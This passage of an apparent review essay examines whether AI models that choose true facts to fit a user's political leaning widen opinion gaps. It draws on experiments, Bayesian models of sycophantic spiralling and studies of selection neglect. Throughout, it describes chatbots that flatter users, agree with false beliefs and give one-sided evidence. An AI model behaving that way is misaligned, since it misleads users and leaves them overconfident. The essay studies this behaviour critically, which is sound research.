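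*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a formal model of an AI that has more information than the person it advises and whose objective includes both accuracy and that person's perceived welfare. This gives the AI an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe, even if its developer does not want to flatter anyone.

This evidence makes it plausible that approval training leads assistants to fit evidence to the user, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that training on their choice of arguments. A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that one would learn from raters who shared the user's leaning and the other from raters who did not, and then compare their selection gaps. Nogueira and colleagues found differences between assistants, which show that development choices matter but don't identify which ones.

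### The wording of the question

The user's wording is the best-supported route by which assistants come to fit evidence to the user. Conlon and Schwardmann's standard opening messages differed only in the leaning they expressed, and this difference changed which arguments the chatbot raised.

How an argument is presented also affects whether a model accepts it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to endorse the same counterargument when the user raised it as a follow-up than when they saw both positions side by side and had to judge between them. Casual pushback swayed them more than a formal critique did, even when the pushback came without any justification. The models could evidently weigh the two positions, but they gave more weight to the user's in conversation.

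A user can also reveal a leaning without stating an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies separately whether a user gives an opinion and whether they give an identity label. When the user gives only a label, a model has to infer their opinion from it before shifting towards that opinion. The results suggest that models do this, which would mean users get answers fitted to a stereotype of their own side. For example, a conservative who supports the driving charge might be shown mostly arguments against it.

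Sometimes the user narrows the answer directly, since people often search in terms that favour what they already believe.

### Memory and personalization

Assistants can carry a leaning from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT does this through a memory of earlier chats and through custom instructions, a text box in which users describe themselves. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* used both to give ChatGPT views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked it about other subjects in new chats. Several questions asked for only three items, so ChatGPT had to choose what to include.

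Its choices often matched the persona. When custom instructions set the persona, its three ways to improve America included securing the border and restoring accountability in government for the Republican, and reforming elections and investing in clean energy for the Democrat. When memory set the persona, its list of the world's three biggest problems put climate change first for the Democrat, and war first and environmental damage third for the Republican. But its answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for every persona, and its choice of news stories followed no political pattern.

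The study is small, with one answer per condition for most questions, and the overlap in vocabulary is another reason for caution. On a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical vocabulary), the Republican and Democratic answers based on memory scored 0.24 on average. The Republican answers based on memory and those based on custom instructions scored 0.23. Answers to the same persona were no more alike than answers to opposing personas, so much of the variation in wording must have come from something other than politics. The evidence for tailoring is in the content of the answers, which the researchers compared by reading them.

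Larger comparisons measure agreement with the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* links stored user profiles to more agreement in several models, but not in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Llama may have been an exception only because it built poor profiles. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility that personalization makes a model both more persuasive and easier for the user to persuade. The assistant would then adopt the user's view and argue for it more effectively. There is less evidence linking memory to the choice of arguments than to agreement.

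### Retrieval

Web search can fit an assistant's evidence to the user only if the user's leaning affects which pages the assistant finds and those pages affect its answer.

Good evidence supports the second step. For their MILLSTONE benchmark, Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine models human-written arguments and asked neutrally worded questions that forced a choice between two positions. The models saw no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mixture, or equal numbers on each side. The models' positions generally followed the balance of the arguments.

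Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about taking down historic statues are a clear example. With no arguments, it split evenly.

| Arguments the model saw | Answers that took the favoured side |
|---|---|
| Only for removal | 100% |
| Three for removal, one against | 93% |
| Only against removal | 97% |
| Three against removal, one for | 59% |

A single dissenting argument can have a large effect on a model's answers. When researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, all its answers were negative about the law. Adding one argument in favour reduced the share of negative answers to 7%. Answers on other issues were much less sensitive, and on some issues even one-sided arguments did not change a model's answers.

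News coverage has a similar influence. Nguyen, Dutta and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania found that selectively giving models articles from left- or right-leaning outlets significantly affected what the models wrote about topics such as immigration and crime reduction.

The first step, that searches follow the user's leaning, is plausible but not established. Neither study varied the user's leaning, and Triedman and Shmatikov supplied the arguments themselves instead of letting the models search. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots recommend different outlets to different personas, but chatbots may not rely on those outlets when they answer questions. If searches do follow the user's leaning, the Affordable Care Act result suggests that one good page from the other side could sometimes undo much of the tilt in the assistant's position.

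### Fixed leans

Assistants differ in their fixed political leanings. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) compared the outlets that three models offered on 24 topics with those in Google News. GPT-4o-Mini favoured right-leaning outlets more than Google News did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did, but only slightly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned modestly to the left.

Such leans can influence readers even when every statement is accurate. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read GPT-4o's. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely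 conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

People who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47. Those who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, although nobody had asked the model to take a side. The average was 3.67 when the researchers told it to frame the events in a liberal way and 3.36 when they told it to use a conservative framing. Karell, the senior author, calls the effects modest in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), but thinks they could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. The summaries differed in both framing and emphasis, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the facts GPT-4o included from the effect of its wording.

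Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested much stronger leans. They assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without telling them that it might be biased. Participants used it to learn about obscure political topics, two that conservatives usually support and two that liberals do. On the conservative topics, opinions shifted as follows compared with the neutral group.

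| Participants | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.85 | +0.98 |
| Republicans | −0.79 | +0.19 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Positive numbers are shifts towards the conservative position, measured in log-odds. For example, +0.98 means the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high. Each column shows what happens when everyone uses the same biased assistant. The liberal version moved both parties by about the same amount. The conservative version moved Democrats more than Republicans, so it should have brought the parties closer together. Republicans probably moved less because they already supported these topics strongly and had little room to move.

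Tailoring would have given Democrats the liberal version and Republicans the conservative one. Democrats would then have moved by −0.85 and Republicans by +0.19, widening the gap between them. The comparison is rough because Fisher and colleagues analysed the two parties separately, but it shows why premise 2 requires user-dependent selection. The same biased models can narrow or widen the gap between the parties, depending on which party uses which model.

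In a second task, participants divided a city budget and discussed it with the model. The largest changes came from people whose model had the opposite political leaning. Democrats with the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5, while Republicans with the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. However, 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion, so they may have been following its advice more than its arguments. In the task on obscure topics, only about 6% asked for its opinion, and most participants began by asking what the topic was.

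Neither task cleanly tests evidence selection. *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the hidden instructions included phrases such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat". The models also framed the budget differently, with one stressing security and the other fairness.

### When a fixed lean could still widen the gap

If an assistant leans the same way for every user, the gap between supporters and opponents of the driving charge changes by the supporters' average shift minus the opponents' average shift, counting shifts towards supporting the charge as positive. If both groups shift by the same amount in the same direction, the gap stays the same.

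Persuasive arguments theory predicts that the gap will usually shrink. Suppose an assistant gives everyone the same four reasons for the charge. Supporters already know three of them and opponents know one, so under the adding rule supporters move by +1 and opponents by +3, and the gap narrows by two points. But if opponents accept only one in four of the new reasons, they move by +0.75, and the gap widens by a quarter of a point although everyone received the same answer.

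Shu and colleagues found that, compared with Wikipedia, the liberal summaries moved liberal readers by 0.21 points and conservative readers by 0.19 in the liberal direction, which left the gap between them almost unchanged. The conservative summaries moved conservative readers by 0.17 points in the conservative direction, but there was strong statistical evidence that they had no effect on liberals. The gap would have grown by about 0.17 points if everyone had read the conservative summaries, and by about 0.38 if each side had read the summaries that matched its politics.

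Distrust is one possible cause of unequal responses. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy, and found that portraying ChatGPT as politically biased made it less persuasive. If only one camp sees an assistant as hostile, that camp will respond less to its arguments. But noticing a slant may not be enough to make people harder to persuade. About half of the people who used Fisher and colleagues' biased models recognized the bias, and their opinions shifted as much as those of the other users.

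People may also choose assistants that share their politics. If liberals mostly used a liberal-leaning assistant and conservatives a conservative-leaning one, each group would hear its own side's case, as it would from a single assistant that tailored its answers. Testing either assistant separately would show a selection gap of zero, because the selection would happen when users chose an assistant.

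## How selected true facts can mislead a careful user

Premise 3 is that users do not correct for selection. Some may never think about it. But even a user who reasons perfectly will fail to correct for it if she is wrong about how the assistant selects the facts it presents.

Perfect reasoning here means Bayesian updating. When a Bayesian sees new evidence, she multiplies her odds on a claim by how many times likelier that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a resident thinks it 50% likely that the driving charge cuts traffic, then hears about a street that has become quieter. If such reports are 1.5 times as common where charges work as where they don't, her odds rise from 1:1 to 3:2, or 60%. But if the assistant looked for a quiet street because she had said she supported the charge, the report is weaker evidence, and she can only allow for that if she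 knows how the assistant chose it.

### One round of conversation

Kartik Chandra and three colleagues model this mistake in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she voices one of the claims, and the more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to voice it. The bot then receives two new facts and reports one. An impartial bot picks at random. A "factual sycophant" never says anything false, but it picks the fact that better fits the claim she just voiced. A trusting user updates her beliefs as if every bot were impartial.

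In the simulations, both bots state only true facts, and each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth. Suppose the charge cuts traffic, and a resident who thinks this is 50% likely happens to say that it doesn't. The impartial bot gives her a misleading fact 40% of the time. The factual sycophant gives her one unless both of its facts point to the truth, so the chance is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. An accurate fact raises her belief in the truth to 60%, and a misleading one lowers it to 40%. On average, her belief therefore rises to 52% with the impartial bot and falls to 47.2% with the sycophant.

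If she had voiced the true view instead, the sycophant would have given her a fact that pointed to the truth 84% of the time. When her belief in the truth is 50%, she voices each view equally often, so her average belief after one round is 52%, the same as with an impartial bot. The damage comes from feedback in later rounds. As she leans further towards the false view, she voices it more often, so the bot picks misleading facts more often. Once her belief in the truth drops below about 29%, the next fact is more likely than not to mislead her. Three misleading facts in a row lower her belief from 50% to 23%.

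This tipping point exists only if the bot selects often enough. With these numbers, a bot that selects on fewer than about 42% of its turns, and otherwise picks at random, reports mostly facts that point to the truth, whatever the user believes. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had an average supporting share of 62%. In the model, an undecided user would see about the same share from a bot that selected on half of its turns, slightly above the threshold. This comparison is rough because the threshold depends on how mixed the evidence is. If each fact pointed to the truth more than about 71% of the time, even a bot that selected on every turn would report mostly facts that did so.

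A real assistant can choose from far more than two facts, which makes selection more dangerous. If it has ten, and each points to the truth 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one is misleading. The assistant can therefore find a true fact to support a false view even when the evidence is fairly clear.

### A hundred rounds

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident in the false claim within 100 rounds. A user who starts at 50% reaches that level after receiving twelve more misleading facts than accurate ones. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of turns in steps of ten percentage points. They also varied whether the bot could invent facts and whether the user knew it might be sycophantic.

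| | Bot can invent facts | Bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | Spirals exceed the impartial baseline from a 10% rate of sycophancy, and reach half of all conversations at 100% | Fewer spirals, but still above the baseline from a 10% rate |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals, above the baseline at rates of 10–50%, then declining | Fewer spirals than for trusting users, but above the baseline from a 20% rate and still rising |

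By a rough calculation with the same settings, if conversations had no time limit, about 0.8% of trusting users with an impartial bot would at some point become 99% sure of the false claim, compared with about 15% of those whose bot selected true facts on every turn. Most of the rest of the second group would become sure of the truth, and sooner than with an impartial bot. Users who start out identical can therefore become nearly certain of opposite conclusions.

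The informed user doesn't know at first how often the bot is sycophantic, so she estimates this from the conversation while also trying to work out which claim is true. She does better in every version, but she spirals more often with the truthful bot than with the one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a bot invents facts on every turn, all of its first ten replies to an undecided user will fit the view she has just voiced. With an impartial bot, that would happen in about one in a thousand conversations. If the bot selects true facts on every turn, about seven of the ten replies will fit, and an impartial bot produces at least that many 17% of the time.

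She also has good reason to keep listening to the truthful bot. She can ignore a bot once she concludes that it invents everything, but selected facts are still informative if she knows how the bot selects them. Suppose the resident at 50% who says that the charge does not cut traffic knows that the bot has two facts and reports one that fits what she says whenever it can. A misleading fact should lower her belief in the truth to 43%, not 40%, because the bot could probably have found one either way. An accurate fact should raise it to 69%, not 60%, because the bot would have reported it only if both facts were accurate. Her average belief rises to 52.6%, slightly higher than with an impartial bot. The selection misleads her only if she doesn't know that it happens or how extensive it is.

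An informed user who starts at 50% and reasons correctly will also become 99% sure of a false claim in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considers possible. Otherwise, she would be wrong more than 1% of the time when she was 99% sure. The model's large effects therefore occur among trusting users. Chandra and colleagues rightly point out that even a very slight increase in spirals could be dangerous among a billion users, but such rare cases would barely change the two camps' average opinions.

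Selection can change what informed people do even when it cannot change their average belief. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who knows it. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the full results of any investigation but can choose which investigation to run. He picks one that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It implicates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She now sees a 50% chance of guilt for those defendants and no chance for the other 40%. Her average belief in guilt is still 30%, but she convicts twice as many people as she would if she knew who was guilty.

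### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University analyse a bot whose evidence does not depend on the truth. In their model, a user voices a hypothesis with a probability equal to her belief in it. The bot then gives her the kind of evidence she would expect to see if that hypothesis were true, and she treats it as an ordinary sample from the world.

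Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, her belief does not change. Let p(h) be her belief in hypothesis h, and p(d | h) the chance of seeing evidence d if h is true. Because the bot draws its evidence from whichever hypothesis she voices, evidence d turns up with probability

p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h), summed over all the hypotheses,

which is exactly how often she expected to see it. After seeing d, her belief in h is p(d | h) p(h) / p(d). Her average belief is therefore

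Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] = p(h), summed over all the possible evidence.

For example, suppose a resident is 70% sure that the charge cuts traffic, and each piece of evidence points to the truth 60% of the time. The next piece has a 54% chance (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) of suggesting that the charge works, which would raise her belief to 77.8%. It has a 46% chance of suggesting that the charge doesn't work, which would lower her belief to 60.9%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is her original 70%.

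Each new piece of evidence still moves individual residents, though, and in a long enough conversation they approach certainty one way or the other. Whether or not the charge works, of 100 residents who all start at 70%, about 70 will end up almost sure that it does and about 30 almost sure that it doesn't.

Under the theorem, people become more extreme, but the average belief of those who started at 70% stays at 70%, and the average of those who started at 30% stays at 30%, so divergence does not change. The factual sycophant produces a different result, as the table shows for a single round in which the charge really does cut traffic and all users are trusting.

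| Source of the evidence | Average belief of those who began at 70% | Average belief of those who began at 30% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial bot | 71.0% | 32.4% | 38.6 points |
| Bot that draws on the voiced hypothesis | 70.0% | 30.0% | 40.0 points |
| Factual sycophant | 72.6% | 30.7% | 41.9 points |

With the factual sycophant, both groups move towards the truth on average, but the group that already believed it moves further, so the gap widens. An impartial bot narrows the gap.

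The theorem depends on how people voice their views. Suppose the resident at 70% always says that the charge works, because she thinks it more likely than not. A bot that draws on her hypothesis will then raise her average belief to 71%. It will lower the average belief of someone at 30% to 29%, which widens the gap. Always stating the likelier view is probably closer to how people behave when they tell an assistant which way they lean.

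### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them with the help of a chatbot running GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two" and then saw 8-10-12, they had a true example of the rule, but it could not reveal their mistake because it also fit their guess.

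| The chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show even numbers picked at random | 29.5% |
| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Show sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

Confidence moved in the opposite direction. It rose by 9.5 points on average when the sequences fitted the guess and by 5.4 with the ordinary chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points when the sequences contradicted the guess and by 56.8 when they were random.

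The gap in discovery rates between participants given random sequences and those using the ordinary chatbot is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. In the planned comparison that isolates selection most directly, participants whose sequences fitted their guess found the rule less often than those whose sequences contradicted it (8.4% against 14.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants using the ordinary chatbot also found the rule less often than those given contradicting sequences, but that difference was significant only on a one-sided test, and the two-sided 95% interval included no difference.

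The ordinary chatbot also didn't differ significantly from the one that fitted sequences to the guess, in either discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths made the stronger claim that the two were equivalent, but for discovery they allowed a margin of 11.9 points, which is wider than the 8.2-point difference between the ordinary chatbot and the contradicting one. Similar results also don't prove that the ordinary chatbot was choosing sequences to fit people's guesses, since it could have been unhelpful in some other way.

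Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guess. People who found the random sequences baffling may have been more likely to give up, which could have exaggerated the results but is unlikely to have created them. If a fifth of the random group had left without finding the rule, its discovery rate would be about 24%, still four times that of the ordinary chatbot. If those with no final rating had not changed their confidence, the average fall would be about 48 points instead of 57.

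The experiment shows most clearly that selected examples keep people confident in a wrong guess. It is less informative about opinions on public questions, because nobody has a stake in a number rule and participants had only three sequences as evidence.

### How a sceptic reads silence

Buyers can counter selected evidence by assuming the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, which gives sellers with better news no reason to withhold it. Economists have studied this defence since at least 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who can withhold facts but cannot lie. Suppose furnaces have ratings from one to five stars, and a seller can either prove a furnace's rating or say nothing. If buyers assume that an unrated furnace is average, with three stars, sellers of four- and five-star furnaces will show their ratings. The remaining furnaces then average two stars,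 so sellers of three-star furnaces do better by showing theirs. Sellers of two-star furnaces then have the same reason to show theirs, and only one-star furnaces go unrated. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) applies the theory to everyday cases, such as a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's lifetime costs.

A buyer can guard against a seller's selective use of facts because she knows what he wants and what else he could have told her, but the user of an AI assistant may know neither of these things about the assistant.

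A furnace seller's motive is always to sell, but an assistant that fits its evidence to the user favours the charge with one person and opposes it with another. A supporter who knew this and received four reasons for the charge and one against could conclude that there are probably few other good reasons for it, since the assistant would have included them. She would learn very little from the shortage of opposing reasons. But if she has not stated her view, the assistant may have guessed it wrongly from her politics. If she then assumes the answer favours her real view, she will discount the wrong side.

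A supporter of the charge also needs to know which arguments exist. A furnace has a rating whether or not the seller reveals it, but when an assistant mentions no strong objection, there may be none, it may not know of one, or it may have had room for only three reasons. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious objection she hasn't heard, and the assistant mentions none. If she believes that it reports nine in ten serious objections, she should lower her estimate to 9%. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a participant had only about a 26% chance of hearing any given opposing argument. At that rate, she should lower it only to about 43%, so trusting the assistant to be thorough makes her far too sure that her side has no serious problem.

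In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts state that a single interested source may be enough if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and what the source wants. Otherwise, competition between sources will not generally solve the problem. Asking a second assistant is therefore not a reliable remedy, especially if it also tailors its answers to the user.

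### Do people discount selected evidence?

Experiments suggest that many people fail to correct for selection even when they have the information to do so. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students summaries of six legal cases and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors, who had read arguments from both sides, had sided with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, and the instructions repeatedly told them so. The missing arguments were easy to guess because both sides used only facts from the summary, which every student had read.

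Students who read both sides predicted an average of 11.3 votes for the plaintiff. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The effect was larger when actors delivered the arguments on video for about four minutes a side. Students then predicted 12.6 votes after seeing only the plaintiff's side, 7.7 after seeing only the defendant's, and 9.9 after seeing both. In both experiments, students who had heard one side were more confident, giving narrower ranges around their predictions. Brenner and colleagues attribute this greater confidence to the consistency of one-sided evidence.

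The bias was greatest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, as they do on many political questions. It shrank when students first rated how strong they expected the missing side's arguments to be. The gap between those who had read the plaintiff's case and those who had read the defendant's then fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, students expected the missing case to be only slightly weaker than the one they had read, so they had mostly failed to think about the other side rather than dismissed it.

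Those students were predicting a verdict on someone else's dispute. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested a situation closer to an assistant that takes the user's side. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if it would otherwise have shown fewer than three. Participants were told these rules and had to answer questions about them correctly before starting.

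In one task, participants saw 150, then 110, 150 and 110. Two more numbers were hidden. They had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. Someone who ignored the hidden numbers would have said 130. The average answer was about 119. In a comparison group, the computer showed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and the average answer was about 110. Across all eight tasks, people made roughly half the correction needed to account for the hidden numbers.

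That average combines two different groups, since 87% of participants who used a consistent method either corrected fully or did not correct at all. Practice with feedback on six similar tasks made no difference. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the average error from 50% to 30% of the error that full neglect would produce, which suggests that many people had not thought of the hidden numbers. People neglected the hidden numbers more when the numbers were more complicated, even though allowing for them was no harder. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants who saw that others had reached different estimates from the same evidence mostly kept their own.

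These results are unlikely to be limited to number tasks. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes.

Users of an assistant have a harder task than any of these participants. Brenner's students knew they were reading one side, and Enke's participants knew the exact rule used to select the evidence and could work out roughly what was missing. Users don't know the rule, and participants in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* thought chatbots that fitted facts to their views were unbiased. Warnings can make people harder to persuade, but people who are merely suspicious still don't know how much to discount what they read. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who eventually suspected their chatbots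 were sycophantic and kept spiralling anyway, although their conversations involved much more than selected facts.

Premise 3 is therefore well supported as a claim about many people, but too strong as a claim about everyone, since a sizeable minority of Enke's participants corrected fully without any help.

### What the models leave out

The users in both models learn only from the bot, whereas real people also read the news, talk to friends and see the traffic for themselves. Suppose a resident who firmly believes that the charge doesn't work hears one fact per round from a factual sycophant and one from an impartial outside source. On average, she hears more misleading facts than accurate ones, 1.04 against 0.96 per round. With two outside facts per round, she hears more accurate ones, 1.56 against 1.44. A modest amount of outside information can therefore stop the drift toward the false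 belief, but only if the source is independent. A newspaper that she chose because it shares her view might make the drift worse.

Prior knowledge gives some protection too. A user who starts 90% sure of the truth needs seventeen more misleading facts than accurate ones to become 99% sure of the false claim, while a user who starts at 50% needs twelve. Chandra and colleagues report that a higher starting belief in the truth makes spirals rarer in all their simulations but leaves the differences between bots much the same.

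The factual sycophant also has an endless supply of new facts, each as strong as the last, whereas arguments run out. If there were only four arguments that the charge fails to cut traffic, each as strong as a fact in the model, and the resident counted each once, they could lower her belief that it works from 50% to no lower than 16%. Repeating them might lower it further if she mistook old arguments for new ones. The supply of facts is larger on questions with new incidents every day, such as crime or vaccine side effects, and an assistant that searches the web can always find another.

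Both models also describe confidence in factual claims, which differs from attitude extremity. A resident can be certain that the charge cuts traffic but support it only mildly because she thinks it unfair to people who have to drive. An assistant that makes her surer of the facts will make her attitude more extreme only to the extent that it depends on those facts.

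## Separating the effect of arguments from that of agreement and praise

Suppose an assistant gives a supporter of the driving charge four reasons for it and one against, and also tells her that she is right and has thought carefully. If she then supports the charge more strongly, the reasons, the agreement or the praise could have caused the change. According to premise 4, the choice of evidence has more effect than validation or perceived consensus. To test this, researchers have to vary the evidence and the validation separately.

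### The ideal experiment

Researchers would first ask participants which way they lean and how strongly, then randomly assign each participant to one of four assistants. Two assistants give equal numbers of arguments for and against, one in a neutral tone and one with agreement and praise. The other two give mostly arguments for the participant's own side, again one in a neutral tone and one with agreement and praise. Suppose average attitude extremity, on a scale from −5 to +5, then rose by these amounts.

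| | Neutral tone | Agreement and praise |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced arguments | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mostly supporting arguments | 0.9 | 1.4 |

One-sided evidence alone adds 0.8 points (0.9 − 0.1), and validation alone adds 0.2 (0.3 − 0.1). Together they add 1.3, which is 0.3 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because praise makes people trust the arguments more. In this example, premise 4 would hold even if all of that extra 0.3 were attributed to validation, because 0.8 is more than 0.2 + 0.3.

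A fifth group would learn only which side the assistant favours, without reasons or praise, to measure the effect of its position. A sixth group would have no conversation about the topic. Without that group, researchers could not tell whether a gap between two assistants arose because one made people more extreme or because the other made them more moderate.

Tone and content are hard to vary separately in practice. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warmer were around 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Someone who tells a chatbot to be friendlier may therefore change its arguments too, and would need to count the arguments in the transcripts to find out.

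The result also depends on how strong each treatment is, as it did in Isenberg's meta-analysis, so the comparison is most useful when both are about as strong as they are in ordinary assistants.

### Validation without facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and five colleagues, reports three experiments that used much of this design and involved 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, discussed it briefly with GPT-4o, then rated both again. One version of the chatbot was instructed to validate the participant's view, another was instructed to question it, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about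 owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. It moderated people's opinions even though participants thought disagreeable chatbots were highly biased, which should have made them less persuasive.

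GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. Iyer takes this as a sign that the default model was not behaving sycophantically. The model may instead have favoured the user's side, but not by enough to pass the break-even point that persuasive arguments theory predicts.

The third experiment bears most directly on premise 4. It had 1,183 participants, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and divided the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that did not. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, the two versions did not differ in their effect on extremity. Rathje and colleagues conclude from this result that facts drove extremity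 and certainty, while validation drove enjoyment. The effect on enjoyment suggests that participants noticed the validation, so faintness probably does not explain why it failed to change their attitudes.

This is good evidence for premise 4, but several features of the experiment weaken it. The comparison between sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots combines two effects, since supporting facts may make people more extreme and opposing facts may make them more moderate. In Iyer's figures, the effects of the two chatbots differed by 4.96 points, and the disagreeable one accounted for 46% of that difference. If the third experiment was similar, a little over half of the gap between the fact-giving versions was polarization.

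Finding a significant difference between one pair of groups but not another also doesn't prove that the two differences are unequal. With 1,183 people in five groups (the four chatbots and a control), each group had about 237. If individual changes in extremity had a standard deviation of 12 points, an experiment of this size would miss a true 2-point effect of validation more than half the time. The sycophantic chatbot's total effect was 2.68 points, so validation could account for a fair part of it without reaching significance.

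The experiment also didn't test an assistant that gives one-sided facts without validating the user. The sycophantic chatbot that supplied facts validated people too. The results suggest that validation has little effect without facts, but they can't show that facts would have the same effect without validation.

Finally, an argument doesn't have to rely on facts. "People have a right to defend themselves" is a reason to oppose gun control, but it contains no checkable fact. If the chatbots without facts offered reasons like this, the result would suggest only that factual arguments move people more than moral ones, not that arguments matter more than agreement.

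### One-sided information in a neutral voice

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) fills part of this gap by varying information and tone independently. The experiment was about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants received search results that either favoured or opposed the reform, and the AI presented these results in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected participants' attitudes to the reform. The sycophantic tone had a separate, smaller effect, and both effects were statistically significant.

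Premise 4 predicts this order, although the result also suggests that validation has some effect. Conlon and Schwardmann's data also support this order, since the supporting share of a conversation predicted its effect better than flattery did.

However, the researchers chose which side of the issue to favor without regard to the participant's leaning, so the experiment doesn't test whether opinions move apart when people on each side hear the case for their own view. Matching the slant to each participant's leaning would have been difficult, because many people have no view on such an obscure reform.

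A flattering tone might push people further towards whichever side the information favours, or it might put them in a good mood and make them warmer towards any proposal. Only the first effect would add to polarization. A chatbot can also flatter someone's questions without agreeing with their opinion, so an experiment on flattery may miss the effect of agreement.

People who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less affected by both the slant and the tone. Persuasive arguments theory predicts the weaker effect of the slant but does not explain the weaker effect of the tone. A simpler explanation for both is that people are harder to influence once they have formed a view on a topic. If so, both effects might be smaller on abortion or immigration.

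### How much of persuasion comes from facts

Other researchers have instructed chatbots to change people's minds to see which methods work. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position using one of eight strategies, picked at random, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

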